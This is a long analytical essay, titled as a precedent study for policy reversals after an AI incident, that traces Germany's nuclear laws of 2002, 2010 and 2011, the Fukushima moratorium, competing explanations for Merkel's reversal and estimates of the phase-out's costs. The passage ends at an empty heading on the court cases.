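# Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium as a precedent for policy reversals after an AI incident

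## What Germany decided between 2002 and 2023

On 14 March 2011, three days after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government suspended a law it had introduced only months earlier to keep the country's reactors running longer. By August, a new law in force required every German reactor to close by the end of 2022. The episode is a test case for whether a single accident can abruptly reverse a government's policy on a technology, and whether a dramatic failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do the same.

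Discussions of this question often use the terms "warning shot" and "policy window". A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger vivid to the public and to governments without itself being the worst case. A policy window is a short period in which large change becomes possible. The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in the 1980s described policy-making as three mostly separate streams: problems, meaning conditions that people have come to see as needing action; solutions, which specialists have often worked out years in advance; and politics, which includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A window opens when the three streams meet, and it can close quickly. Germany had a solution ready well before the accident, because parliament had legislated an exit from nuclear power in 2002.

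### The laws of 2002 and 2010

A coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder negotiated that first phase-out with the four large power companies. The two sides signed an agreement in June 2001, and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, turned it into a law dated 22 April 2002. According to *10 Jahre nach Fukushima* (2021), by the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), the law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity that it could still generate, enough for a total working life of about 32 years. The reactor had to close once it had used up the allowance. The law set no age limit, so a reactor that stood idle for a time could run to a later date. Companies could also move allowance from older reactors to newer ones. The law also banned the construction of new plants.

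The 2002 phase-out law set no closing date, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). Press accounts usually say the first phase-out was to end in 2021, but that year was a projection from the law's electricity allowances. Stade closed in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005, which left 17 reactors.

After the 2009 election, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Free Democrats (FDP) kept the principle of a nuclear exit but treated nuclear power as a bridge until renewable sources could replace it. The lifetime extension, in force from 14 December 2010, added to the allowances of 2002. The seven reactors that had started up by the end of 1980 received the equivalent of eight more years of output, and the ten younger ones received 14 more years, an average of about 12 years.

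The new law had no closing dates either, so estimates of when the last reactor would stop varied. The German broadcaster DW gave 2036, while an Inter Press Service report, carried by Global Issues as *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany*, gave the late 2040s. DW's estimate fits the law better, because adding 14 years to the projected date of 2021 gives about 2035.

### March 2011

On 11 March 2011, 87 days after the lifetime extension took effect, an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The water knocked out the emergency power that the cooling depended on, and three reactor cores melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave the area. The accident ranks at the highest level on the international scale for nuclear accidents, a level only Chernobyl had reached before.

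Within a day, on 12 March, some 60,000 protesters formed a human chain at the Neckarwestheim plant in the south-west, and the government announced extra safety checks. Merkel was still defending German standards on 13 March. In a television interview (transcript in Bundesregierung, 2011), she pointed out that her coalition had tightened the safety rules when it extended the plants' lifetimes, though she took the events in Japan as a reason to look again.

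The next day she suspended the extension for three months. "This is a moratorium," DW quoted her as saying. According to Inter Press Service, she named only two reactors for shutdown, Neckarwestheim 1 and Biblis A, and said Germany could not yet do without nuclear energy. Both reactors would have closed around the end of 2010 if the coalition had not extended their lives, so suspending the extension meant shutting them down. On 15 March the government decided to take the seven oldest reactors off the grid, according to *Reakcja RFN na awarię elektrowni atomowej w Japonii* (Zawilska-Florczuk, 2011), written for a Warsaw research institute. Later official chronologies list both decisions under 14 March.

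Merkel based the moratorium's shutdowns on the Atomic Energy Act, which she read as allowing a temporary stop, and the plants went offline by official order. The moratorium also suspended the lifetime extension, but the only basis for that was her announcement. Brigitte Zypries, legal spokeswoman of the opposition Social Democrats, objected the same day in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Kein Moratorium ohne Gesetz* (2011) that a chancellor cannot set aside an act of parliament by declaration. The extension remained law until August.

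Sources disagree on whether the moratorium covered seven reactors or eight because some include Krümmel, a plant near Hamburg. The order applied to the seven reactors that had started up by 1980: Biblis A and B, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1 and Unterweser. Krümmel was newer and outside the order, but it was already offline and never restarted, and parliament closed it with the other seven that summer. Biblis B and Brunsbüttel were also offline in March for operational reasons, as BASE notes, so the order stopped only five reactors that were producing power.

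In March, Merkel said that the situation after the moratorium "will no longer be the same" as before (Bundesregierung, 2011). Then, on 27 March, the Christian Democrats lost the state election in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold and home of the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state (DW, *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*, 2021). Polls had pointed to the defeat, and the opposition had dismissed the moratorium as an election manoeuvre. Merkel still called it a pause after the election. In an interview published on 16 April, she said the older plants were offline so that the review could proceed calmly, and that the government would wait for the results (Bundesregierung, 2011).

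### The two commissions

The government consulted two bodies during the three months. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing expert panel that advises the environment ministry, dealt with the engineering. On 17 March the Bundestag called for a new risk analysis of all German plants, and the ministry gave the commission the task the same day, with a deadline of 15 May. The ministry wanted to know whether the plants' design limits (the worst flood, earthquake or power failure that a plant must withstand) were correct, and how much each plant could take beyond them.

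The commission answered only the second question. It acknowledged this in the summary chapter of its report, which the American campaign group Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League attached in English to *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011). For each hazard, the commission defined a basic level and three higher grades of robustness. At the highest grade, it regarded a failure to cool the fuel or contain radioactivity as practically excluded.

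The German plants compared well with Fukushima. The commission considered a tsunami of that kind practically impossible in Germany. Fukushima had not been built to withstand a wave expected about once in 1,000 years, whereas every German plant had significant margins against a flood expected once in 10,000 years. Each German plant also had more emergency generators than Fukushima, at least two of them protected against outside impacts, and at least one additional secure power supply. But most operators had not supplied enough information to show whether their batteries could keep vital systems running through a blackout of ten hours or more.

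A plant's age did not reliably predict its results. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's English summary, *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, operators had fitted older plants with separate emergency systems, some of which earned high grades. Biblis A and B, among the oldest reactors in the country, received the top grade for flooding, as did Emsland, one of the newest. Unterweser could not be shown to meet even the lowest flooding grade.

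The newer reactors and Krümmel had proof that they could withstand the crash of a Phantom fighter jet. Unterweser, Isar 1 and Neckarwestheim 1 had full proof only for the lighter Starfighter, and for Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1, even that depended on further evidence. The seven reactors without full proof for the Phantom were the same seven that the government had ordered off the grid two months earlier. There was not yet proof that any German plant could survive the crash of an airliner.

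The commission expressed strong reservations about all of this. It had worked for two months and, for lack of time, had postulated its criteria instead of deriving them from analysis as it normally would. It had assumed, without checking, that operators had carried out the safety improvements already required of them. It also considered it methodologically wrong to combine a plant's grades into an overall verdict. Its 116-page statement, dated 16 May, did not make an engineering case for closing all 17 reactors. It also gave no recommendation on whether the seven oldest should close for good, according to the German Environment Agency's *RSK publishes safety review report*. The chairman, Rudolf Wieland, told reporters that no plant had earned the highest grade on every criterion, but that the failings seen at Fukushima were absent in Germany, The Local reported.

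Merkel created the other body, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, in early April to judge whether using nuclear power was still responsible. Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, president of the German Research Foundation, chaired the commission, whose 17 members included politicians, scientists, a cardinal and a trade unionist. It delivered its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), on 30 May.

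Its members wrote that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the danger of nuclear power, though they did not think it had made German reactors any more dangerous. They gave reasons for taking this change seriously. The accident had happened in a high-tech country, and for weeks nobody could say how far the damage would reach. It was also caused by an event that the plant's designers had not provided for, which showed how much technical risk estimates depend on their assumptions.

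The commission's members disagreed about the ethics. Engineers commonly measure a risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. By that formula, a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a million people is equivalent to one death a year. One camp rejected the formula for nuclear power. They argued that probabilities are meaningful only within the limits designers have assumed, and that the damage from the worst accidents has no clear bounds in space or time. They also argued that a society cannot learn by trial and error, as it does with road safety, when the damage from an error would be unacceptable. They wanted to rule out such an accident and refused to weigh it against any other consideration.

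The other camp held that every energy source carries risk, so the only sensible course is to compare them by both the probability and the extent of damage. The result of that comparison may differ between countries and decades. These members concluded that Germany in 2011 had less risky replacements for nuclear power and should therefore use them.

Both camps could therefore sign the same recommendation, to end nuclear power as soon as less risky sources could replace it. Their agreement depended on the factual premise that enough of these sources existed. The commission was confident of this for renewable energy and reduced consumption, but less so for fossil fuels, which it included only on condition that Germany kept to its climate targets. It judged that Germany could complete the exit within a decade and that the eight reactors then offline, with 8.5 gigawatts of capacity, should never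 restart. It proposed a yearly review to decide which of the other nine could close and when.

### The law of 2011 and the last closures

The government presented its bill on 6 June, a week after the Ethics Commission reported. The bill adopted the ten-year horizon but set a latest closing date for each reactor in place of yearly decisions. On 30 June, 111 days after the accident, the Bundestag passed it by 513 votes to 79 with 8 abstentions, according to the Bundestag's official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011). Social Democrats and Greens voted with the governing parties, and most of the opposing votes came from the Left party, as the Umweltbundesamt notes in *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*. The law took effect on 6 August 2011. The Constitutional Court later upheld most of it but required some redress for the operators.

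| | 2002 phase-out | 2010 lifetime extension | 2011 phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the law | 22 April 2002 | 8 December 2010 | 31 July 2011 |
| Output allowance per reactor | About 32 years of operation in total | The 2002 allowance plus 8 years (start-up by 1980) or 14 years (later start-up) | The 2002 allowance |
| Fixed closing dates | None | None | One for each reactor |
| End of the last reactor | About 2021 (projection) | About 2036 (projection) | 31 December 2022 |
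| Reactors closed at once | None | None | Eight |

The 2011 law set the end of nuclear power more than a decade earlier than the lifetime extension had. It changed much less compared with the 2002 law, and the last reactor was due to close a year later than projected under that law. Unlike the 2002 law, it set fixed closing dates, which stopped companies from spreading a reactor's electricity allowance over more years, and it closed eight reactors immediately. Some of the eight lost little compared with the 2002 rules. Biblis A, Biblis B and Neckarwestheim 1 had used up their original allowances by October 2015, according to figures before the Federal Constitutional Court, while the other five still had allowances for electricity that they could no longer generate themselves.

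The remaining nine reactors closed in stages. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* lists the closures of Grafenrheinfeld in 2015, Gundremmingen B in 2017, Philippsburg 2 in 2019, and Grohnde, Gundremmingen C and Brokdorf in 2021. Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 were due to close at the end of 2022.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reduced Germany's energy supply and reopened the debate over the nuclear exit. The Green economy minister, Robert Habeck, reluctantly agreed to hold two of the last three reactors in reserve until mid-April 2023. Christian Lindner, the Free Democrat finance minister, wanted all three to run well into 2024. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the dispute with a formal directive that kept all three running until 15 April 2023. They shut down that day, three and a half months after the date set in 2011.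 In March 2026, DW reported, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat like Merkel, said that he regretted the exit but that it could no longer be reversed.

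## Why Germany reversed course: three explanations

Merkel said that the Fukushima accident had changed her mind about the risk of nuclear power. Her opponents attributed the decision to a state election two weeks away. Many political scientists point to decades of protest and a nuclear phase-out that parliament had already passed into law once. All three explanations can be partly true, but they differ on how much the accident itself influenced the decision.

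### A changed judgement of risk

Merkel explained her reasons most fully in *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (Merkel 2011), a speech to the Bundestag on 9 June 2011. Her argument was based on residual risk, the danger that remains once a plant meets every safety requirement. She said people can accept that risk only if they are convinced that an accident will not in practice happen. She had been convinced of this for high-technology countries with high safety standards until an accident happened in Japan. In her view, the damage from such an accident could be so widespread and long-lasting that it exceeded the risks of every other energy source.

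She argued, as the Ethics Commission had ten days earlier, that Fukushima had cast doubt on the risk assumptions politicians have to rely on when they decide about energy. She said everyone knew Germany would not suffer a tsunami like Japan's. Her argument has some force, because a bad error in a country with comparable engineering is a reason to trust German calculations less, even if German plants face different hazards.

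Merkel applied the same reasoning to the power supply. Her government planned to let the grid regulator keep one of the closed reactors in reserve for two winters, because she was no longer willing to dismiss a national blackout as too unlikely to prepare for.

How far Fukushima should have shaken confidence in German reactors depends on why the plant failed. *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) notes that the plant's designers had prepared for a tsunami of at most 5.7 metres, that the waves reached an estimated 15 metres, and that people had warned of much larger waves for well over a decade. On these facts, the operator and its regulator had neglected a known hazard, which is weaker evidence against risk analysis in other countries than an unforeseen hazard would have been. The British government took roughly this view. According to *Climate policies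 after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013), its review attributed the accident to inadequate safety specifications and a singular event that was extremely unlikely in northern Europe.

By 14 March, Merkel was saying that something science had considered impossible had happened. In an April interview (Bundesregierung, *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #15/11*, 2011), she said that she had always supported nuclear energy and that a great deal had changed for her personally.

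Merkel's 2024 memoir, which a review on the German politics site Blog der Republik quotes at length, dates her change of mind to the evening of 12 March. In her office, she told Guido Westerwelle, the vice-chancellor and leader of the Free Democrats, that they had to rethink nuclear power without taboos, and he agreed. By her account, the coalition's leaders settled on the moratorium the next evening, though she was still defending German safety standards on television that day.

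Merkel's memoir also makes her change of mind look smaller than it did at the time. In June 2011 she told the Bundestag that she had campaigned for the lifetime extension. In the memoir, she recalls that senior figures in both governing parties pressed for a generous extension at a meeting on 5 September 2010, and that she agreed to avoid a coalition crisis. She writes that she had warned them people would see it as the end of the phase-out, not a delay. If her account is accurate, the accident gave her a reason to undo a law she had never much wanted. But she wrote it long after the extension had become an embarrassment, so it is weaker evidence than what she said in 2011.

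### The election in Baden-Württemberg

Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate were due to vote on 27 March. Christian Democrats had governed Baden-Württemberg for more than five decades, and its premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of longer reactor lifetimes. He was already in trouble over Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild the state capital's main railway station that had set off large protests and lifted the Greens in the polls. The result also mattered nationally, because state governments hold the votes in the upper house of the federal parliament.

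Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, wrote in *Is Mrs. Merkel Irrational?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) that he could find no technical reason to shut the reactors immediately. He thought the coming election influenced everything Merkel did on nuclear policy between 11 and 27 March. Mappus, who had vowed to keep Neckarwestheim 1 running, announced that it would close permanently.

The best-known evidence for an electoral motive is a remark attributed to Economics Minister Rainer Brüderle. On 14 March, the day the moratorium was announced, he spoke to the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the main industrial lobby. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* obtained the minutes. According to DW's *Energy vs. Elections* (2011), they recorded Brüderle attributing the moratorium to the pressure of the coming state elections and adding that decisions were not always rational as a result. Brüderle told parliament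 that the minutes misquoted him, and the BDI's chief executive, Werner Schnappauf, backed him. An unnamed member of the BDI's executive committee then told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the minutes were abridged but correct, The Local reported, and Schnappauf resigned over the leak.

Brüderle probably did say something of the kind. He was speaking to worried business leaders, though, and had good reason to suggest that the government had not really turned against them. His words show how one minister explained the decision to industry, but they are not direct evidence of Merkel's motive.

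Merkel has come close to conceding that votes mattered. She and her party's leaders had agreed to announce the moratorium on Tuesday, after meeting the premiers of the states with reactors, but Westerwelle went public on Monday morning. She writes that she was annoyed but understood him, because whoever reversed course fastest at that moment was king. The reviewer at Blog der Republik takes this as a plain reference to votes. In Fortune's *Angela Merkel, once celebrated as one of the world's most popular politicians* (2024), Norbert Lammert, a former Christian Democrat lawmaker, also named public opinion as an important factor in the nuclear exit.

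The Christian Democrats lost the Baden-Württemberg election on 27 March, but the moratorium could still have been an attempt to win it. The election can explain why the government acted within three days of the Fukushima accident, before any review of the reactors. The permanent exit is harder to explain this way. The Bundestag passed it three months after the vote, so any electoral motive for the law must have lasted beyond that election.

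The political scientist Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, explains the reversal by party competition. Parties compete to "own" issues, meaning to be the party voters trust most on them, and the Greens owned nuclear power. If the Christian Democrats adopted the nuclear exit, the Greens would lose their best argument at every later election. Germany held ten state elections between 2011 and 2013, seven of them in 2011, followed by a federal election.

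Schneider's team surveyed parties, ministries, firms, research institutes, campaign groups and other organisations active in climate and energy policy. It asked about their positions, whom they thought influential, and with whom they cooperated and exchanged information. Of the 48 organisations with usable answers, 36 favoured the energy transition. These held more than three-quarters of the influence, on a measure that gives more weight to being named by influential organisations. In Schneider's model of which pairs exchanged information, similar views made almost no difference once he accounted for cooperation, reputation and the tendency of contacts to be mutual and to cluster. He concluded that organisations with opposing views still talked to each other, and that supporters of the transition dominated an inclusive network.

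These findings are weak evidence about motive. The survey ran from August 2011 to October 2012, after the law had passed, so it cannot show who had changed their mind in March or why. The Free Democrats did not take part, and few ministries answered. Schneider's case for electoral calculation rests mainly on other evidence. In 2013, Merkel's party won its best federal result since 1990 and the Greens lost support, but by then the euro crisis had taken over the political agenda. He also cites Markus Söder, then Bavaria's environment minister, who pushed for the moratorium in 2011 and now holds the opposite view.

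Söder later changed his position, which is a good reason to doubt that he was ever convinced, but Merkel did not change hers. The pro-solar site Sonnenseite credits her with keeping her word and treats the exit as proof that governments can learn. However, she never had to defend the exit against a hostile majority, since the balance of opinion among political and social groups began to shift only about a decade later, according to Schneider.

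Schneider describes two teams that studied the debate itself, using press coverage to map which political actors backed which claims before and after the accident. Both found that before the accident, the governing parties were on one side and the opposition and many civil society groups were on the other. Afterward, nearly all of them opposed nuclear power. One team later concluded that the exit came largely from intense public debate and not from party politics. Schneider objects that such maps show when politicians changed position but not whether they did so from conviction or calculation. His own survey cannot show this either.

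### Prepared ground

Germany was unusually ready to leave nuclear power before the accident. The 2010 extension had revived the anti-nuclear movement, and activists had planned the human chain of 12 March well before the earthquake. According to Merkel's memoir, 20,000 more people came than forecast, so about two-thirds of the 60,000 might have come without Fukushima. Renewable sources' share of German electricity had risen from about 10% in 2005 to 20% in 2011. The 2002 phase-out gave the government a policy to return to, and firms and officials had spent years planning around it.

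In a University of Toronto working paper, Hoffman and Durlak asked why the accident had a large effect in Germany but little in the United States and France. They use the idea of a "shelf life", meaning that a disaster elsewhere stays relevant to a country's politics only as long as people there keep connecting it to their own situation. They compared figures on reactor construction, closures and output, and coded the causes that official reports and safety documents in the three countries gave for the accident.

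American and French documents mostly attributed the Fukushima accident to an extreme natural event, which made it seem remote from domestic plants. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission described it similarly. Since experts in all three countries proposed modest technical improvements, Hoffman and Durlak argue that safety concerns alone would have led all three governments to the same policy. They attribute Germany's different response to three mechanisms: a renewables industry eager to replace nuclear power, protesters who drew on old ties between Germany and Japan, and the Ethics Commission's clear moral message.

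The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. The growth of renewables shows that an alternative existed, but not that the industry influenced the decision in March. The Ethics Commission reported eleven weeks after the moratorium began, so it can help explain the law but not the moratorium. Hoffman and Durlak themselves see some truth in the charge that Merkel created the commission to legitimise a change of course.

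Their case is stronger on protest and the press. They cite a study of newspapers in the weeks around the accident, which counted 211 German articles about Germany's own plants and 50 French articles about France's. The historical ties between Germany and Japan are less convincing as a cause, because the United States has close ties with Japan too. German campaigners instead used Japan's reputation for technology. On 12 March the Green leaders Claudia Roth and Cem Özdemir said the accident had shown that nuclear power was uncontrollable even in a high-tech country like Japan. Merkel, whom they opposed, gave almost the same reason two days later, though she may have reached it independently.

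### The same accident in other countries

The United States, France and Britain reacted less drastically to Fukushima than Germany did, which suggests that the accident by itself did not refute the case for nuclear power. The American regulator set up a task force, which made 12 recommendations and concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States. France ordered a "hardened safety core", extra protection for the systems a plant needs in an extreme event. A French law of 2015 aimed to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75% to 50%, but the government presented it as a way to diversify supply. Britain kept its plans for new reactors.

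Leaving nuclear power would have been far harder for France than for Germany, because reactors supplied about 74% of French electricity in 2010. But dependence does not explain why the United States and Britain kept nuclear power, which supplied about 20% of each country's electricity, slightly less than Germany's 23%. Germany was not in greater physical danger either. Schneider cites a comparison of wealthy countries in which Germany ranked low in both reliance on nuclear power and exposure to natural disasters.

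Italy and Switzerland also turned away from nuclear power. In May 2011 the Swiss government decided not to replace the country's reactors when they closed, and in June Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power in a referendum. Both steps were smaller than Germany's, because Italy had already shut its last reactors after Chernobyl and Switzerland let its existing plants keep running.

Japan is the strongest counterexample to the view that the accident alone was decisive. In August 2012, nearly half of respondents to a government poll wanted to end nuclear power by 2030, and in September the government announced a strategy to end it in the 2030s. But the full cabinet never approved the strategy, as Skea and colleagues note, and operators began restarting reactors in 2015. Although the disaster happened in Japan, the country lacked most of what made an exit practical in Germany. It imported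 more than 80% of its energy, had no earlier exit law to restore, and had required its utilities to get only 1.35% of electricity from renewables by 2012.

Differences in public opinion do not fully explain why the countries responded differently. In an American poll, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% in 2008 to 43% just after the accident, though some of that drop may predate Fukushima. American policy did not change. In Germany, most people already opposed nuclear power, and the opposition parties had been gaining in the polls for months, partly on this issue, according to DW. Hibbs, in Arms Control Wonk, says that in Germany fear has repeatedly risen sharply after an accident, and opinion has then slowly returned to an even split. If he is right, a government that wanted to use the public mood to pass a law had to act quickly.

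### Cause or trigger

The explanations disagree about what would have happened without Fukushima. All three opposition parties rejected nuclear power, and a federal election was due in 2013. If the Social Democrats and Greens had won, they could have restored the 2002 law, and the accident would only have brought the change forward. If Merkel's coalition had stayed in power, the extension might have lasted into the 2030s, and the accident would have caused the reversal itself, not just its timing.

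The country comparison supports the view that Fukushima worked as a trigger because Germany was already prepared for an exit. But the accident also brought the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats to vote for one, which decades of protest had not done. A law passed by the Social Democrats and Greens alone would have been open to repeal at the next change of government, as the 2002 law was.

Merkel's motive is a separate question, and government papers could do most to answer it, especially notes from the coalition leaders' meeting on the evening of 13 March and any polls or reactor assessments the chancellery had requested by then. If the leaders had seen polling on Baden-Württemberg but no advice on reactor safety, the electoral explanation would be much stronger. German polls that asked the same question in 2010 and in spring 2011 would show whether politicians were following a sudden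 change in opinion or giving in to a majority that already existed. Comparing more countries would help less with motive, because governments can make the same choice for different reasons. The published recollections of those involved do not settle the question. Wolfgang Schäuble, then finance minister, also raises the electoral motive in his memoirs, but according to Blog der Republik he does not make clear whether the initiative came from Merkel or Westerwelle.

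## Whether the reversal was a mistake

The main criticism of the phase-out is that it caused deaths. Coal plants replaced much of the electricity that the closed reactors would have generated, and coal smoke shortens the lives of people who breathe it. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, including harm to health and climate that no one pays for directly. Deaths from air pollution made up most of that cost.

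### Estimating the cost

The three economists had to work out which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would mislead, because much else changed. Between 2010 and 2017, coal became cheaper and Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled. If the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar plants could have pushed coal output down. So coal may have replaced some nuclear power even though coal plants generated about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010.

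In a working paper of the same title, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) described their method in detail. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records of the share of capacity at which individual plants ran. The model predicted this share from inputs including the weather, each plant's fuel costs and location, the availability of other plants, and the demand left over after wind and solar power. The economists treated every cross-border connection as a power plant, so the model also predicted imports.

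They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017. The first run used actual conditions. The second assumed that the closed reactors had kept running at 80% of capacity, and subtracted that output from the demand left for other plants. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effect. On data not used in training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in yearly output. The yearly figure matters more because the costs build up over years.

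By this estimate, the closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants generated 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they would have otherwise, gas plants generated 8.3 more, and net imports were 10.2 higher. Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants were higher by 13%, and wholesale electricity prices by 3.9%. Using published estimates of the health damage around European coal plants, the economists calculated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million, a standard type of estimate based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

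| Effect of the closures (working paper) | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Avoided accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (the items are rounded) | 12.2 |

The $12 billion total, which people still quote, comes from the first version of the working paper, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019). It was worth about €11 billion at the time, so even the top of the range published in 2022 is roughly a quarter lower. The working paper itself showed that the total was sensitive to assumptions about air pollution. When the economists valued a death at $3 million, as the OECD does for Germany, the total fell to $6.4 billion. When they estimated deaths from pollution monitors near the plants instead of from reported emissions,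 the cost of those deaths halved to $4.3 billion. The published range is the better figure to use, but the estimate of 1,100 deaths goes with the older $12 billion total.

### The accident risk needed to break even

Safety alone would justify the closures only if they prevented enough expected accident damage to offset their yearly cost of €3 billion to €8 billion. If a major accident cost €500 billion, a figure used here only for illustration, the closures would have to cut the yearly probability of such an accident by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. That is equivalent to preventing one major accident roughly every 60 to 170 years.

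Jarvis and colleagues did a similar calculation with their older figures. They assumed that without the phase-out the last reactor would have closed in 2032, which put the phase-out's total cost at about $250 billion over 21 years. A high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore break even only if keeping the reactors open had carried a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale within those 21 years.

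The actual risk was probably far lower. The economists cite a statistical analysis of past accidents by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as large as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years across all the world's reactors. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors. If German reactors were as dangerous as the average, the country's yearly risk was at most about 0.05%, less than a tenth of the lowest break-even figure in the example. At that risk, an accident would have to cost more than €6 trillion, well over a year of Germany's economic output, for the reversal to break even.

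The members of the Ethics Commission who refused to multiply probability by damage would not accept this calculation. A society may choose to accept large losses to rule out a catastrophe, and Jarvis and colleagues concede that a government could have made that choice, though they think it would have to be extremely averse to risk. But the commission's recommendation also depended on less risky sources being able to replace nuclear power, and in the first seven years most of the replacement came from fossil fuels. That is a problem for both of the commission's camps, because coal smoke is almost certain to cause deaths, even if no one can identify the victims.

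### The case for the exit

Defenders of the exit doubt that anyone can calculate accident risk reliably. Ahlswede (2026), head of research at the nuclear waste office BASE, argues in *Nichts gelernt aus Fukushima?* that even high-technology countries cannot fully control the residual risk. He points out that the Japanese parliament's inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and he sees regulators elsewhere coming under growing political pressure, above all in the United States. He also argues that refits cannot bring old reactors up to modern safety standards, which matters for Germany because the lifetime extension would have kept its oldest reactors running for eight more years. These arguments are a good reason to distrust engineers' calculations for a single plant. They are a weaker objection to estimates based on past accidents,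 since those accidents include the ones that weak regulators failed to prevent.

A related argument is that nobody can insure a nuclear plant against the worst case. The Japan Center for Economic Research put the cost of Fukushima at 35 trillion to 80 trillion yen over 40 years, or about $330 billion to $750 billion, and Japanese society will bear most of it. German law made operators liable without limit but required them to hold only €2.5 billion in cover, and no power company could have paid for damage on Fukushima's scale. Nuclear electricity was therefore cheaper than it would have been if plant owners had carried the full risk. Published estimates put the combined cost of accident risk and waste storage at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. Jarvis and colleagues also tested a cost of $30 per megawatt-hour, and the benefit of the phase-out rose only to $2 billion a year.

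Radioactive waste is a weaker argument for closing reactors early. Germany has no permanent site for its most dangerous waste. The government of Lower Saxony chose a salt dome at Gorleben in the 1970s, but decades of protest followed and the repository was never built. The law sets 2031 as the target for choosing a new site. Closing the reactors limited the amount of waste, but Germany needs a repository either way. Waste is a stronger argument against building new reactors than against running existing ones for another decade.

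The exit also seemed likely to end a conflict that had brought violent clashes between protesters and police since the 1970s. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81% of German residents favoured the phase-out. Their cost estimate leaves out the value of settling the dispute, which is hard to quantify. But the settlement did not last, and when the last reactors closed in April 2023, two-thirds of Germans surveyed wanted them to run longer, according to DW.

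The last part of the defence is that the exit helped renewable energy grow. After the decision, the government raised its target for the renewable share of electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out caused all of that increase, about 30 terawatt-hours a year, their estimate of its cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. The argument therefore has some merit, but the extra renewable energy would offset only about 15% of the harm. To make up for the rest, the exit would have to have caused far more renewable growth than the higher target required.

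### What the exit is compared with

People who disagree about the exit often have different ideas of what would have happened without it. The comparison most favourable to Merkel is with the 2002 law. Under that law, most of the seven reactors in the March order would have closed by around 2012, or somewhat later if long stoppages had left some of their allowance unused, and Germany's newest reactors were not expected to run longer than they did. Compared with that law, the 2011 decision took away a few years of output from some older plants, and most of the deaths in the economists' estimate would have happened anyway.

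The estimate fits the 2010 lifetime extension much better, because it assumes that all the closed reactors would have kept running until at least 2017. The extension was the law when Merkel announced the moratorium, so it is the fairest standard for judging her decision. By that standard the decision looks like an expensive mistake, mainly because Germany could have used its new wind and solar power to close coal plants before nuclear ones. The result is less certain for later years, because each lost unit of nuclear electricity would have replaced less coal as the share of renewables grew, and a different government might have repealed the extension anyway.

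Some critics compare the exit with keeping every reactor running indefinitely. Before 2002, operating licences had no time limit, but the 2002 law and the lifetime extension both capped how much more electricity each reactor could generate. In November 2026, Ulrich Gräber, a former power plant manager, said that with all its reactors Germany would be almost as climate-friendly as France. The fact-checking site Faktenfackel, in *Wäre Deutschland mit Kernkraft fast klimaneutral?* (2026), rated this misleading. German electricity would be much cleaner, but its emissions would still be three to seven times the French level, and electricity accounts for only part of a country's emissions.

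A narrower question is whether Germany should have kept the three reactors that closed in April 2023. Jendrischik (2026), in *Graichen-Satz*, an article on a clean-energy blog, estimates that they would have lowered electricity prices by 0.2 to 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Households would have saved money, but only a small part of their bills. This decision was also separate from the 2011 reversal. Merkel's law required the reactors to close by the end of 2022, but Scholz's government postponed the closure until April 2023 because of the energy crisis, and it could have chosen a later date.

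### The court cases

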